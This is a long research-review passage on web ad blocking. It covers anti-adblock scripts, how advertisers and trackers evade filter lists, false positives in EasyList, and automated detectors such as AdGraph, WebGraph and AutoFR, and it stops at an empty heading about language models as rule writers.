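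A website can also detect the ad blocker with an anti-adblock script. The site usually places bait on the page, a harmless element that matches a filter list's rules for ads. If the bait is missing when the script checks, the visitor probably has a blocker.

Iqbal and colleagues describe how Business Insider detected ad blockers. The site requested a script named `advertising.js` from another server. If the script arrived, the page set a cookie recording that the visitor had no ad blocker. If the request failed, the cookie recorded for 30 days that the visitor had one. Other sites add an empty box with an advertising-style name to the page and measure its height, which is zero if a hiding rule has removed the box.

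Filter lists can counter ad-blocker detection by letting the bait file load. The French site Numerama used a file called `ads.js`, which a general EasyList rule blocked. EasyList added the exception `@@||numerama.com/ads.js`, so the file loaded and the site detected no ad blocker. A list can also block the detection script itself or hide the warning. EasyList's policy is to act only if a script limits what the site does or seriously disrupts browsing, so more specialised lists have covered most of these scripts.

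Four studies measured how common the scripts were:

| Study | Websites | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nithyanand and colleagues | Top 5,000 | Detection scripts shared by more than five sites | 6.7% |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Top 5,000 | Matches with the Anti-Adblock Killer list | 8.7% |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Top 100,000 | Matches with the Anti-Adblock Killer list | 5.0% |
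| Drazner and colleagues | Top 5,000 | Any match with Nano Defender over several months | 13.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Top 10,000 | Code that ran differently with an ad blocker | 30.5% |

Detection methods became more sensitive between 2016 and 2018, which may explain some of the apparent rapid growth in anti-adblocking. In *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (2016), Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues grouped similar scripts and read 1,882 groups by hand. They presented their result as a minimum because they could not recognise scripts with disguised code and left out scripts that only a few sites used. The two studies that used filter lists could find only scripts that volunteers already knew about. Anti-Adblock Killer matched 8.7% of the top 5,000 sites, but Iqbal and colleagues found that EasyList's own rules matched 0.4% of the same sites.

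In *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2018) loaded each site with and without an ad blocker and compared which parts of its code ran. This method can reveal a script that isn't on any list and displays nothing to the visitor.

Most of the detection scripts showed visitors nothing. Of the 335 sites where Nithyanand and colleagues found ad-blocker detection, only six displayed a message when the researchers visited with a blocker. An earlier survey cited by Iqbal and colleagues found visible reactions on 686 of 100,000 sites. Many sites apparently detected blockers just to count them. Others switched to different ads, asked for a subscription or redirected the visitor.

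Where a site did show a warning, the lists often failed to remove it. *ShadowBlock*, a paper on an experimental browser that hides its ad blocking from scripts, found that dedicated filter lists defeated 59 of 201 warnings (29%). The paper reported that the browser defeated all 201, but its developers had an interest in showing that lists perform badly.

Recent figures are harder to compare. *From Third-Party to First-Party* found an ad-blocker warning on 32 of 2,300 front pages (1.4%). The real share is probably higher, because more than a third of the pages either failed to load or refused access, and the test used an unusual set of rules that avoided the addresses used as bait. YouTube's 2023 campaign, which wore out uBlock Origin's volunteers, also shows that the number of sites with warnings is a poor measure of how many people see one.

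### Finding evasion by what a script does

A script behaves the same way after it is moved to another address. In *Improving Web Content Blocking With Event-Loop-Turn Granularity JavaScript Signatures*, Chen, Snyder and colleagues (2020) used this fact to find scripts that the lists had missed. Two of the four authors worked at Brave.

A browser runs JavaScript in turns. A script runs until it gives up control, and then the browser handles the next event. The researchers modified Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, to record what each script did in each turn, such as changing the page, storing data or sending a request. They kept the actions that always happen in the same order and combined them into a signature for that turn. Then they searched for signatures that appeared both in a script that EasyList or EasyPrivacy blocked and in one that neither list blocked.

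Short signatures match unrelated scripts by accident, so the researchers set a minimum size. They also required each signature to include at least one action relevant to privacy or security. The remaining 2,001 signatures matched 3,589 unblocked scripts on 10,973 (12.48%) of the 87,941 websites recorded. These scripts affected popular and unpopular sites about equally. The number of matches depends heavily on the minimum size, since the 3,472 shorter signatures they discarded matched more than 150,000 unblocked scripts.

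They sorted the 12,044 places where an unblocked script appeared into four groups:

| How the script differed from the blocked one | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same code at another address | 7,924 | 65.8% |
| Different program containing some of the same code | 3,505 | 29.1% |
| Same code written into the page | 498 | 4.1% |
| Same code bundled with useful code in one file | 117 | 1.0% |

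EasyPrivacy, for example, blocks a script from Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring websites, by domain and file name. On its own website, Dynatrace put all 203,000 lines of the script into the page itself, so there was no separate request to block.

Bundling gives list editors a harder choice, because blocking the file also removes the useful code. Bundling was rare in this study, but the method may have missed cases. Site owners may also bundle scripts without thinking of ad blockers, since common programming tools combine files automatically to make pages load faster.

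The 12.48% measures what the lists missed, and only part of it is evasion. Chen and colleagues say their categories describe mechanisms and do not imply any goal. The 3,505 instances of shared code often involve two different programs that use the same library, and neither is necessarily an attempt to avoid a rule.

Google Analytics, which records visits to a website, makes up two thirds of the instances at another address. The researchers found its code at 125 unblocked addresses, used by 5,283 sites, and they describe site owners copying the script away from Google's server. One company served it as `wutangtrack.js`. But according to their list of the most common hosts, 5,157 sites loaded scripts with matching signatures from google-analytics.com itself. These scripts were unblocked because EasyPrivacy's rule named a different file on that domain. If these 5,157 sites are largely the same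 ones, most of them never copied the script.

A small correction to that rule could then remove much of the apparent evasion. The researchers wrote 586 new rules for the scripts that had changed address, and list editors accepted many of them. Such rules can't block code that is inside the page or bundled into a file the page needs.

### Tracking through the website's own servers

Advertising companies now sell websites ready-made ways to move tracking to the site's own domain. This tracking collects the data that advertisers use to choose ads and measure their results, but it does not put more ads on the page, so it is mainly a problem for EasyPrivacy.

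One older technique uses the domain name system, which translates domain names into server addresses. A website creates a subdomain, such as metrics.example.com, and makes it an alias for a tracking company's server. The browser then treats the tracker as part of the site. *SST-Guard* cites research that found this technique on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites, with use growing by 21% over 22 months.

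With server-side tracking, the browser sends the data to a server that the website controls, and that server passes it on to the tracking company. An ad blocker cannot observe the second transfer because it happens outside the browser. Google introduced a version for Google Analytics in August 2020, and Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and others sell similar products.

There is direct evidence that server-side systems are meant to get around ad blockers. *SST-Guard* quotes the Interactive Advertising Bureau, the industry's trade body, recommending them because they "mitigate ad-blocking threats". Meta tells customers that ad blockers affect its server-side system less than its ordinary tracking code.

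The study found server-side Google Analytics on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular sites. The server-side version threatens the main advantage of a filter list, which is that one rule can cover many sites. A single rule for google-analytics.com used to work on every site that sent data there. If each site chooses its own subdomain and path, editors may need a separate rule for each one.

So far, most websites have not used that freedom. About 72% kept Google's default path, `/g/collect`, and many chose obvious subdomain names such as "sgtm" or "gtm". EasyPrivacy's 93.5% block rate therefore depends on website owners' reluctance to change default settings.

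The researchers found that a minority, 223 sites, made more effort and encoded the contents of their requests so that the names of Google's parameters no longer appeared in the address. The company Stape sells a template that does this. Defences that look for aliases would also miss most of the sites, since 73.5% of those using a separate subdomain connected it directly to a server's numerical address.

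*From Third-Party to First-Party*, partly funded by Google, reports that EasyList and EasyPrivacy together flagged only 27.5% of roughly 120,000 addresses that served scripts handling probable tracking cookies. Both results can be correct because they concern different stages. The 93.5% refers to requests that send data to a website's server for Google Analytics, while the 27.5% refers to script downloads. Even when a script is downloaded, its later requests could still be blocked in many cases.

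The lower figure also includes much more than evasion. The study counted a script if it read or set a first-party cookie that looked like a long-lived identifier, and most requests for such scripts went to third parties. Some of these cookies also had other purposes, such as detecting bots.

The researchers looked for combinations of parameter names that were at least ten times as common in the addresses of tracking scripts as in other addresses. They turned these into 181 rules and tested them on addresses they had set aside. The rules matched 63% of the tracking addresses and wrongly matched 3% of the others, while EasyList and EasyPrivacy flagged none of the tracking addresses.

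The lists were bound to score zero on that last test because the researchers had built the test set only from addresses that both lists had missed. The paper's abstract says that the new rules block 63% more requests than existing lists, but in the test they caught 63% of what those lists missed. If that rate held for all the missed addresses, using the new rules alongside the old lists would raise coverage from 27.5% to about 73%.

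The 3% false-positive rate could be a problem in ordinary browsing, because most requests on a real page have nothing to do with tracking, while the test contained equal numbers of tracking and other addresses. If 100 of 1,000 requests were for tracking scripts that the lists miss, the new rules would catch 63 of them and wrongly block 27 of the other 900. About 30% of the requests they blocked would be legitimate.

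The set-aside addresses also came from the same crawl as the ones used to write the rules, so the test does not measure how long the rules would last once website owners could read them and rename their parameters.

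## What do filter lists break, and how long does it stay broken?

A rule that matches too much can hide a shop's products, stop a video or disable a login button. Of the EasyList reports that Alrizah and colleagues could link to a fix, 30% were about wrongly blocked content. That share was higher than the 23% among all forum topics because editors confirmed fixes for wrongly blocked content more often than for missed ads.

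These figures describe complaints, which are a poor guide to how often pages break. Someone who sees an ad knows the blocker missed it, but someone who sees no comment section may assume the page never had one. The two kinds of complaint also came from different people, with anonymous visitors and new forum members sending 57% of the linked reports about false positives but only 31% of those about missed ads. Some of these people were probably owners of the affected sites, who had no reason to return after complaining.

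### How long an error lasts before anyone reports it

To determine when an error began, Alrizah's team had to find out when the rule and the content it wrongly matched first existed together. Websites change, so the live page would often no longer have shown the error years later. In *SINBAD*, El Hajj Chehade, Siby and Troncoso (2024) checked 170 EasyList complaints by hand and could reproduce about 41% of them overall, and 27% of those more than two years old.

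Alrizah's team therefore used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old copies of web pages. For each report, the researchers applied the version of EasyList that fixed the error and the version just before it to an archived copy of the page. If the earlier version removes three ads and a search box, and the later version removes only the ads, the search box is the false positive.

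Next, they searched the archive to find when the site had that element, and EasyList's history to find when the editors added the rule. If the site added its search box in March and the editors added the rule in June, the error began in June.

The team scanned 2,203 pages this way and reproduced 570 errors. Users reported about 15% within a day and just under 25% within four days. More than half lasted over a month before anyone reported them. Popular and obscure sites showed much the same pattern at first, but the longest-lasting errors, some well over 600 days old, were mostly on sites with too little traffic for Alexa to rank. These sites have few visitors who use an ad blocker, and even fewer who would know where to report an error.

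The month in this result is the time that passed before anyone told the editors about a false positive. They then took about two days on average to fix it. The preprint of *Blocked or Broken?* wrongly cites the result as evidence that editors often take over a month to respond to evasion. Alrizah's team had no data on how long missed ads went unnoticed. Its closest figure for evasion is an average delay of 10.3 days before EasyList replaced a rule in the 553 known cases where a site had changed an ad's attributes.

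The 570 errors are not a random sample. The researchers dropped 309 pages because the archive had no copy from near the right date, and 82 because the address now redirected elsewhere. Another 76 sites were missing from the archive, some because they were obscure and some because they disallowed crawlers. Small sites are therefore probably underrepresented, and since their errors lasted longest, a complete sample might show longer delays. The sample also excludes anything behind a login and any error that nobody reported.

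The dates contain a smaller bias in the same direction. EasyList's history records the exact day a rule was added, but the archive records only the first day it copied the page with the new element. If the element came after the rule, the error may have begun weeks before that copy. A long error doesn't necessarily do much damage, though, since a year-long error on a site with ten visitors a day may affect fewer people than an hour-long error on a large site.

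### Why so few people report a broken page

In *Defining “Broken”*, Nisenoff, Borem and colleagues (2023) studied what people do when a blocking tool breaks a page. They read 18,932 reviews and issue reports about ten browser extensions and surveyed 95 people, 46 about extensions and 49 about browsers with built-in blocking.

Of the 46 extension users, 42 remembered at least one broken page, and 28 of those had never reported one to anybody. Eight had used a reporting feature in the tool, and one had contacted a filter list. Quicker remedies were more common, with 29 having reloaded the page and 29 having switched the extension off for that site. Only nine had edited the list of things to block. Switching off the blocker usually makes the page work, but it brings back all the ads and trackers, and the list's editors never hear about the faulty rule.

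People also often ignore minor damage. In the same survey, 83% said they would try to fix their main streaming service if it didn't load, but only 22% said they would try to restore a missing image on their main news site.

The sample was small, and the researchers gave participants a checklist of problems, which may have prompted some doubtful memories. An earlier survey found that only 37.5% of people had experienced breakage. The reviews are skewed toward complaints because the researchers kept only those with three stars or fewer. Three of the ten extensions (HTTPS Everywhere, NoScript and Decentraleyes) are also not list-based ad blockers.

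By the paper's own counts, about 42% of the threads that mentioned breakage also mentioned disabling the tool to some extent (2,396 of about 5,700). The paper reports over 90%, but that is the share of the roughly 2,650 threads that mentioned any remedy. In 864 threads, someone had uninstalled the tool or suggested doing so.

People seem to report more problems when reporting is easy. Nisenoff and colleagues cite a talk in which Brave said it received over 2,000 reports a day through a button in its browser, while EasyList's forum collected 5,272 topics about false positives in nine years. Brave's count probably includes many duplicates and reports of sites broken for other reasons, so only part of the difference reflects errors the forum missed.

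### Where the errors come from

Alrizah's team blamed EasyList for an error if the site was already using a name when the list added a rule that matched it, and blamed the site's designers if the rule came first. By this test, the list caused about 65% of the errors and designers caused about 35%. On the 500 most popular sites, designers were to blame more often than the list.

This probably understates how often broad rules are at fault. If a designer added a page called advice.html after a rule as crude as `adv` was written, the breakage would count as the designer's fault, though the designer could hardly have checked the name against 70,000 rules. Gaps in the archive add to the bias, because an element older than the rule also counts as the designer's fault if its first archived copy is later than the rule.

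Of the rules that caused false positives, 54% were new ones that editors had added to block an ad the list had missed. Another 18% came from changes to existing rules, including 4% that editors had deliberately made more general. About 11% arrived when EasyList absorbed other lists, and the remaining 17% were already in EasyList in 2009. Among the rules that wrongly blocked requests, 68% matched a piece of text in the address and did not name a particular domain.

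A forum post titled *adblock is blocking joomla classifiedscomponent "adsmanager"* describes a typical case. The poster, giveortake, ran a site with a classified-ads component called Adsmanager. The rule `_adsmanager/$~stylesheet` blocked everything except style sheets in any folder whose name ended in `_adsmanager`. The folder's name looked like advertising, but the classified ads were what people came to the site to read.

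*Blocked or Broken?* explains why editors find such errors hard to avoid. An editor who finds a tracking script on one site can block it there with the rule `||tracker.example/bad.js$domain=site.example`, then load the site to check that it still works. Without `$domain=site.example`, the rule protects visitors to every site that uses the script. But some of those sites may depend on other functions in the same file, and the editor has no practical way to visit them all, so users end up testing the rule after it has reached them.

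### What a wrong rule cost Autotrader UK

In June 2019, dozens of people told the car marketplace Autotrader UK that they couldn't see any cars. Its staff eventually worked out that everyone affected used an ad blocker, and traced the fault to a rule in EasyList. Digiday reports that the missing listings came from the site's car dealers, so the rule had hidden the site's main content.

One of Autotrader's two ways to get its listings back was to change its own code, as ad-blocker makers generally recommend. AdBlock's help page tells site owners to look for a file or folder with a name that resembles an ad, and to rename it if possible. Josh Butts of Ziff Media Group, which ran several shopping and editorial sites, told Digiday that it was sometimes simpler "to change things on our end". But renaming fixes only one site, and the rule can still break others.

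Autotrader had too many pages to change, so it asked for an exception on EasyList's forum. It got its listings back after nearly a week of dispute with an editor. It had no independent body to appeal to, because EasyList's maintainers also decide on complaints. EasyList warns in its terms for such requests that its editors "won't rush any decision" and that an exception for one site could oblige them to make exceptions for everyone else.

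Digiday gives no figure for lost business, and Autotrader's parent company did not comment. Iqbal's team cited a figure of 18% for ad-blocker use in the United States. If the same share of Autotrader's visitors used a blocker, they could have found no cars on the site for a week after the complaints began, and for however long the error had lasted before then.

In the six months before the article, EasyList had also broken the buy buttons on the shopping site The Inventory, the video player on Animal Planet's site, the menus on Fandom and the layout of the job site Indeed. Most of the repairs were quick. Autotrader had enough visitors to notice a problem and enough staff to diagnose it. A smaller operator may have to be lucky enough to have a user who works out the cause. On the electronics forum EEVblog, a member started a thread called *EEVblog was added to the blocked websites in EasyList*,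 explaining that people with ad blockers now saw mostly text and that somebody would have to contact EasyList's editors.

### Exceptions that let ads through

When a site owner persuades a filter list's editors that a block is a mistake, the editors usually add an exception rule. Alrizah's team counted 869 cases in which editors corrected a false positive this way. An exception overrides every blocking rule, so an advertiser who can make a request match the exception gets past the whole list.

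Advertisers can get past a filter list by using an abandoned domain that the list still exempts from blocking. EasyList added an exception for shackvideo.com in November 2010. The domain's registration ended in May 2016, and another website then used the domain to deliver ads. EasyList's editors noticed in January 2017 and deleted the exception. By then, the unchanged rule had exempted the new site's ads for up to eight months.

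An advertiser can also exploit a loosely written exception without owning the domain it names. In January 2014, EasyList added this rule:

`@@||redtube.com*/adframe.js`

Its purpose was to let adframe.js, a bait file for detecting ad blockers, load from redtube.com. The Jerusalem Post's site, jpost.com, later loaded ads from an address of this form:

`redtube.com.umamdmo.com/vp?...&q=/adframe.js`

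The domain is umamdmo.com, and its owner can put anything in front of it, including "redtube.com". The exception matches a domain name that begins with redtube.com, followed by any characters and then "/adframe.js", which the advertiser added as a meaningless value at the end of the address. A caret after "redtube.com" would have prevented this, because a dot is not a separator.

EasyList discovered the abuse in November 2016, 34 months after adding the exception. Alrizah's team does not say when jpost.com began exploiting the exception, so the abuse lasted at most 34 months. The exception was meant to repair one site, but because it was missing a single character, any advertiser who read the public list could exploit it.

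### Sites that break themselves

Some sites deliberately link their ads to ordinary content, so that a rule against the ad removes the content too. Alrizah and colleagues found such sites but did not count them. A visitor sees a broken page, blames the ad blocker and may switch it off. The site can benefit whether the editors add an exception, which brings the ads back, or do nothing, which leaves the page broken.

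Companies now sell this as part of "ad recovery", software that helps publishers regain revenue lost to ad blocking. AdGuard's *Websites crash, blame ad blockers* describes what happened on FlatpanelsHD, a site that reviews televisions. The page loaded more or less correctly, then displayed a message that the domain html-load.com was "broken". A few seconds later, the layout collapsed into plain text and links. A second message attributed this to a bad rule in the ad blocker.

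AdGuard examined the code and found that the recovery script itself had deleted every style sheet on the page after detecting that something was blocked. AdGuard found similar messages on dozens of sites. In another case, the Russian portal Mail.ru added code that hid its news section from people with ad blockers, then e-mailed users blaming ad blockers.

AdGuard makes an ad blocker, so its claim that bad rules hardly ever wreck a whole layout serves its interests. Its account of the deletion is easier to trust because anyone who visited the page could inspect the script. Because of such scripts, list editors may receive complaints that describe a broken page accurately but get the cause wrong.

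### Predicting breakage before users meet it

Researchers who propose new rules still often check for damage by eye. A person tested the rules that the program *AutoFR* (2022) generated automatically, and found breakage on 10 of 272 sites. For *From Third-Party to First-Party*, two authors compared screenshots of 2,300 front pages with and without their rules, and judged that 1,464 seemed to work as expected. Software may be able to do some of this comparison. *XBIDetective* (2025) uses AI models that interpret images to find pages that look different in two browsers, though its developers did not design it for ad blocking. Neither a person nor software can tell from a screenshot whether a button works.

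*Blocked or Broken?* presents the first fully automatic system for predicting whether a rule will break a page. Three of its six authors worked at Brave. The researchers found many examples of broken pages in EasyList's edit history, where editors mark repairs to broken pages with "P:" and new ad-blocking rules with "A:". Undoing a repair breaks the page again, so each "P:" edit gave the researchers a change that breaks a known page, while the "A:" edits gave them changes that did not break pages.

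They loaded each page with and without the change in a modified version of Brave that recorded which scripts ran, what they fetched and what they altered. They used these recordings to calculate 433 measurements, such as the number of frames that disappeared. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on 1,966 cases, of which 1,011 were broken. The most useful measurements were the change in the amount of data the page sent and the size of the blocked files. The amount of text that blocked scripts would have added did not help, perhaps because ads contain a lot of text too.

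The classifier reached an AUC of 0.88, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen harmful change a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the system checked only each site's landing page and never clicked on anything, so it would have missed an order form that fails when someone submits it.

El Hajj Chehade and colleagues found that this was a serious gap. Between 25% and 44% of the complaints they checked, depending on the ad blocker or list, involved a fault that appeared only after someone clicked, scrolled or typed. They also doubted the older system's training data, because they could not reproduce 66 complaints by hand and the system's test for whether an old fault still existed had wrongly accepted 55 of them.

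Their own detector, SINBAD, loads a page three times, with no list, the faulty list and the corrected list. It estimates which parts of the page matter to a visitor, clicks or types in a few of them, and judges each changed part separately. On 218 complaints from AdGuard's users, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 65% for a rebuilt version of the older classifier. The comparison is less informative than it looks because the researchers couldn't run the older classifier's original code and left out 8 of its 40 most important measurements. Also, 143 of the 218 cases were broken, so labelling every case broken would have been right 66% of the time.

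SINBAD's false alarms matter more for everyday use, because most list changes leave most sites unharmed. When the researchers tried six changes on 106 websites, SINBAD found one fault that nobody had reported and raised five to eight false alarms in most of the tests. Some came from a programming error, and without those the false positive rate was 2.9%. Others came from pages like YouTube's, which show different content at every visit. The researchers estimate that solving this too would lower the rate to 0.63%.

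They calculate that 20 copies of the program could test a list on the 10,000 most popular sites in about a day. With a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the test would produce about 290 false alarms for EasyList's four editors to check. With a rate of 0.63%, it would produce about 63. The test would also leave out the small sites where Alrizah's team found the longest-lasting errors.

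## Did automated detection do better than hand-written rules?

Advertisers can easily change the addresses and names that filter lists match, so researchers have tried to build detectors that rely on something harder to change, such as what an ad looks like or how it got onto the page. On ordinary pages, the best of these did almost as well as the filter lists, partly because researchers used the lists to train and score them. Most did much worse when someone tried to fool them. Programs that draft rules for editors look more useful, though the editors still have to check the rules.

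### The argument that blockers should win

*The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) argued that the contest would not escalate forever and that users had reason for optimism. A site whose ads are blocked can disguise the ads or detect the blocker. The blocker can then hide itself or disable the detection code. The site's only remaining move is to disguise that code better, because the user controls the browser and code on a page can't switch off an extension.

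For disguised ads, the argument relies on the law. The United States and the European Union require advertisers to make their ads recognisable to people as advertising. The researchers reasoned that if people can recognise an ad, software that uses the same visible cues can too. An advertiser could escape detection only by breaking the law or by changing its pages in ways that annoyed every visitor.

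They called this perceptual ad blocking and built a prototype. It looks for ad labels rather than web addresses or markup. These labels include Facebook's "Sponsored" and the AdChoices icon, which the industry puts on ads chosen from a person's browsing history. The prototype finds boxes of a likely size, searches them for the icon with approximate image matching, and reads any text inside images. It can also simulate a click to check that a label leads to a page about advertising.

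Facebook was the obvious test because it had begun giving ads and ordinary posts identical containers in August 2016, and Adblock Plus could not block the ads in Facebook's news feed when the paper appeared. The prototype found all 50 Facebook ads in a sample. On 100 news sites, it found 208 of 212 AdChoices ads and wrongly flagged three other frames.

Those figures cover only ads with a label the program could recognize. In a separate sample of 173 ads on news sites, 107 (62%) had the AdChoices icon and 37 (21%) had no label at all. A blocker that relied on AdChoices would therefore have missed more than a third of the ads. The researchers expected labelling to improve as the industry matured.

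Perceptual blockers were attractive because they saved work. A filter list needs new rules as websites and advertising scripts multiply, while a perceptual blocker needs new code only when there is a new labelling standard. The prototype's AdChoices module took 28 lines of code and its Facebook module took 63, on top of a 578-line shared library.

### Fooling a detector that works by sight

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied that a visual detector would start a new arms race, one less favorable to ad blockers. They mainly used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. With a copy of the classifier, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects its confidence that the image is an ad. The attacker then shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers that confidence, and repeats this while keeping the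 total change too small for a person to notice.

The researchers attacked seven detectors, four of which appear here:

| Detector | What it looks for | Missed before the attack | Change that fooled it | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing | AdChoices logos | 3 of 41 | Up to three transparent rows or columns | 100% |
| Text recognition | The word "AdChoices" | 1 of 17 | Faint changes to the logo | 100% |
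| Percival | Ads in frames | 3 of 33 | At most 2 steps in 255 per colour value | 100% |
| Screenshot detector | Ads anywhere on the page | 6 of 30 | A nearly transparent mask over the page | 100% |

The most worrying result for a blocker is the mask, a 20-kilobyte image that the researchers made from 200 screenshots of news sites and repeated across the page. It hid every ad from the detector in 20 screenshots of other news sites, so a publisher could copy it without doing any research. An ad network can change only its own ads, but one pattern still hid 95% of the ads in a test on BBC pages.

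The same method can produce false positives. A harmless-looking footer triggered the screenshot detector on 19 of 20 pages, which would let a site discover that a visitor had a blocker. On Facebook, an altered image in one person's post could make the detector hide someone else's post, because the detector used the whole screenshot to locate ads.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that an ad blocker is in nearly the worst position possible for a visual classifier. The advertiser can download it and take as long as needed to prepare an attack, while the blocker has to decide almost at once, on an ordinary computer, without hiding legitimate content. Keeping the code secret gives little protection, because an attacker can learn enough by feeding the detector images and watching the results. Retraining the detector on known attacks takes more effort than making new ones.

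The researchers' test pages came from only ten news sites, and the detectors did not adapt. Adblock Plus had not released Sentinel, its screenshot detector, so the researchers attacked an imitation. They report no case of an advertiser using an adversarial image. Facebook was already evading blockers with less effort by scrambling the HTML of its "Sponsored" label.

Both of Storey's stated premises still hold, since users control their browsers and people can recognise the altered ads. But the argument also relies on an unstated assumption that software can recognise whatever a person can, and that assumption fails. Advertisers also escape the penalty for disguising an ad, because visitors don't notice the change and the ad keeps its legal label. Controlling the browser doesn't help users either, because advertisers can study a program that runs on the user's computer.

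Filter lists are public too, so secrecy never protected them. But an editor can block a new address by adding one line of text, while a developer whose classifier has been evaded has to retrain it and may not know whether the next small change will get past it again.

The attack also doesn't undermine half of Storey's case, because a blocker can still hide from the page's scripts. The prototype that did this blocked ads undetected on all 50 sites in the researchers' test.

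### Judging a request by how it arose

Another approach examined the events that led to a request. Suppose a news page loads a script from an advertising company, the script inserts a frame, and the frame requests an image. *AdGraph* (Iqbal, Snyder and colleagues, 2018) modified Chromium to record the whole chain as a graph. The points in the graph are page elements, scripts and requests. The lines between them record which element contains which, which script changed what, and what caused each request.

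Before a request leaves the browser, AdGraph calculates 64 measurements from this graph. Some describe the graph's structure, such as how many connections an element has or whether a script created it. Others, called content features, describe only the request, such as the length of its address or whether it goes to a third party. A random forest of 100 decision trees then votes on whether the request is advertising or harmless.

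The researchers trained and tested AdGraph on 540,341 requests from popular sites, treating eight filter lists' labels as correct. AdGraph agreed with the lists 95.33% of the time, with 89.1% precision and 86.6% recall. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the lists marked only 19% of the requests as ads or trackers, so a program that labeled every request harmless would have agreed with them 81% of the time.

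When AdGraph and the lists disagreed, the lists were sometimes wrong. The researchers examined 282 images that AdGraph flagged and the lists did not, and judged 132 of them to be ads or trackers. AdGraph did worse with scripts. Of 100 that it alone flagged, 11 were clearly for advertising or tracking and another 22 had mixed purposes. On 110 popular sites, AdGraph caused major breakage about as often as the lists (5.9% against 6.4%), but it caused more problems once minor faults and crashes were included (15.0% against 11.4%). Three of the paper's six authors worked at Brave.

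In *WebGraph*, Siby, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) then tested whether an advertiser could evade AdGraph by changing its addresses. They rebuilt AdGraph in a Firefox-based research tool and randomly altered the domains and parameters of requests it had caught. Only 8.72% of the altered requests got through. When they also let the advertiser use a subdomain of the visited site, the figure rose to 96.62%. If every advertiser did this, AdGraph's recall would fall from 92% to about 3%.

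The cause was that AdGraph depended on a few facts about the address. Its three most informative measurements were the length of the address, whether the domain was a subdomain of the visited site, and whether the request went to a third party. Some sites were already using domain-name aliases to give trackers subdomains of the site, although AdGraph's developers had thought it would be hard for advertisers to move to the first party.

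WebGraph therefore replaced the content features with measurements of how information moves. A tracker has to store an identifier in the browser and usually has to share it with other companies. WebGraph records which scripts and requests read or write stored values, and whether a value from one company's cookie later appears in a request to another company.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Evasion with a first-party subdomain |
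|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph, all features | 92.3% | 88.9% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| WebGraph, with content features | 94.3% | 92.2% | 94.1% | Not given |
| WebGraph, without content features | 86.9% | 80.6% | 90.0% | 8.3% |

With the same address changes, WebGraph's recall would fall only from 90% to about 83%. But on pages where nobody is evading detection, about 19 of every 100 requests it flagged without the content features were harmless according to the lists, compared with about 8 when it used them. That is a lot for something that blocks requests automatically, and some of the harmless requests would be for files a page needs.

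A more determined advertiser could also rearrange the page. Siby and colleagues simulated one that could query WebGraph without limit while adding elements, rerouting redirects and encoding identifiers. On 100 fairly small pages, it got an average of 52% of its blocked items through when it could enlarge the page's graph by a fifth. The researchers still call WebGraph robust, which seems generous, but the attack had practical drawbacks. The search took a median of 29 minutes per page, and the result might stop working when the page changed. The alterations also made WebGraph block unrelated items, which broke 5 of the 21 pages that reviewers could check for this.

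### Which systems reached users

Storey's prototype had about 30,000 users on the Chrome store within weeks of its release in April 2017. It highlighted ads instead of blocking them because the researchers wanted to avoid legal and ethical objections.

Parts of the idea reached mainstream blockers. By 2019, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Adblock Plus supported rules that match images, and uBlock searched Facebook posts for the "Sponsored" label. Both features expanded what a list could express, but people still wrote the rules. Percival was a modification to Chromium and Brave, and AdGraph was a modified version of Chromium. Brave's researchers and others later extended AdGraph's recording method into PageGraph, a research tool that Chen and colleagues used to find scripts that had moved to new addresses.

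AdGraph loaded 78% of sites faster than Adblock Plus did, so speed doesn't explain why lists remained the default, at least in its case. Distribution was a bigger obstacle. Iqbal and colleagues found that recall fell by 16% when they rebuilt AdGraph as an extension, because an extension can't reliably tell which script caused a change. AdGraph's full benefit therefore depended on a browser maker adopting it. Like hiding rules, a purely visual detector acts only after the download, and it also can't find invisible trackers.

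Lists are also easier to repair. If a rule hides a shop's products, an editor can find that rule and add an exception, whereas a forest of 100 decision trees has no single line to correct. The detectors could not have replaced the lists completely, because their developers needed the lists' volunteers to define what counted as an ad. If the volunteers stopped, the training labels would go out of date along with the lists.

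### Programs that write rules for editors

A detector can avoid some of these problems by running on a researcher's computer and producing ordinary rules. It does not need to be fast, an editor can inspect the rules, and every existing blocker can use them. Siby and colleagues intended WebGraph for this use. With seven machines, they could crawl and analyse 10,000 sites in about 17 hours, fast enough to update a list daily.

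*Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* applied the approach to websites for Albania, Hungary and Sri Lanka, where few volunteers maintain lists. The system first classifies each image or frame as an ad or not. It then traces the chain of requests back from the ad to find an earlier point that it can safely block, usually a script. A rule against the script lasts longer than a rule against the image because the image's address may change on the next visit.

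The first version judged images by appearance alone, much as Percival did, and reached 95.5% precision on its original test data. On a fresh crawl two to six months later, precision fell to 48.8%. Part of the drop came from the mix of material, since ads made up about half of the first set but only about 22% of the second. With unchanged error rates, that difference alone would have lowered precision to roughly 86%. The rest was a real decline, as the share of harmless items wrongly flagged rose from about 4% to 25%. This decline came from testing on a newer and broader sample of the web, not from any attack by advertisers.

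Adding AdGraph-style information about the page raised precision to 92%, with 75% recall. This comparison favours the new version because the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of the same newer crawl, so the result doesn't show how well it would have worked a few months later. The rules they generated blocked 3,349 more ads and related files on 6,475 pages, about one for every two pages. Three of the five authors worked at Brave.

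*AutoFR* drafts filter rules without a person. It treats the choice of rules as a bandit problem, trying candidates on a site and learning from the results which ones remove ads without visible damage. The user decides how much damage to accept. In the researchers' tests, it took a few minutes per site to produce rules that blocked 86% of ads, compared with 87% for EasyList.

That is a striking result for an unattended program, but it reflects only one point in time. EasyList's editors also have to respond when a site changes its ads the following week. AutoFR could run again, and the work involved would depend on how often it had to revisit each site and who checked the new rules.

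### Language models as rule writers

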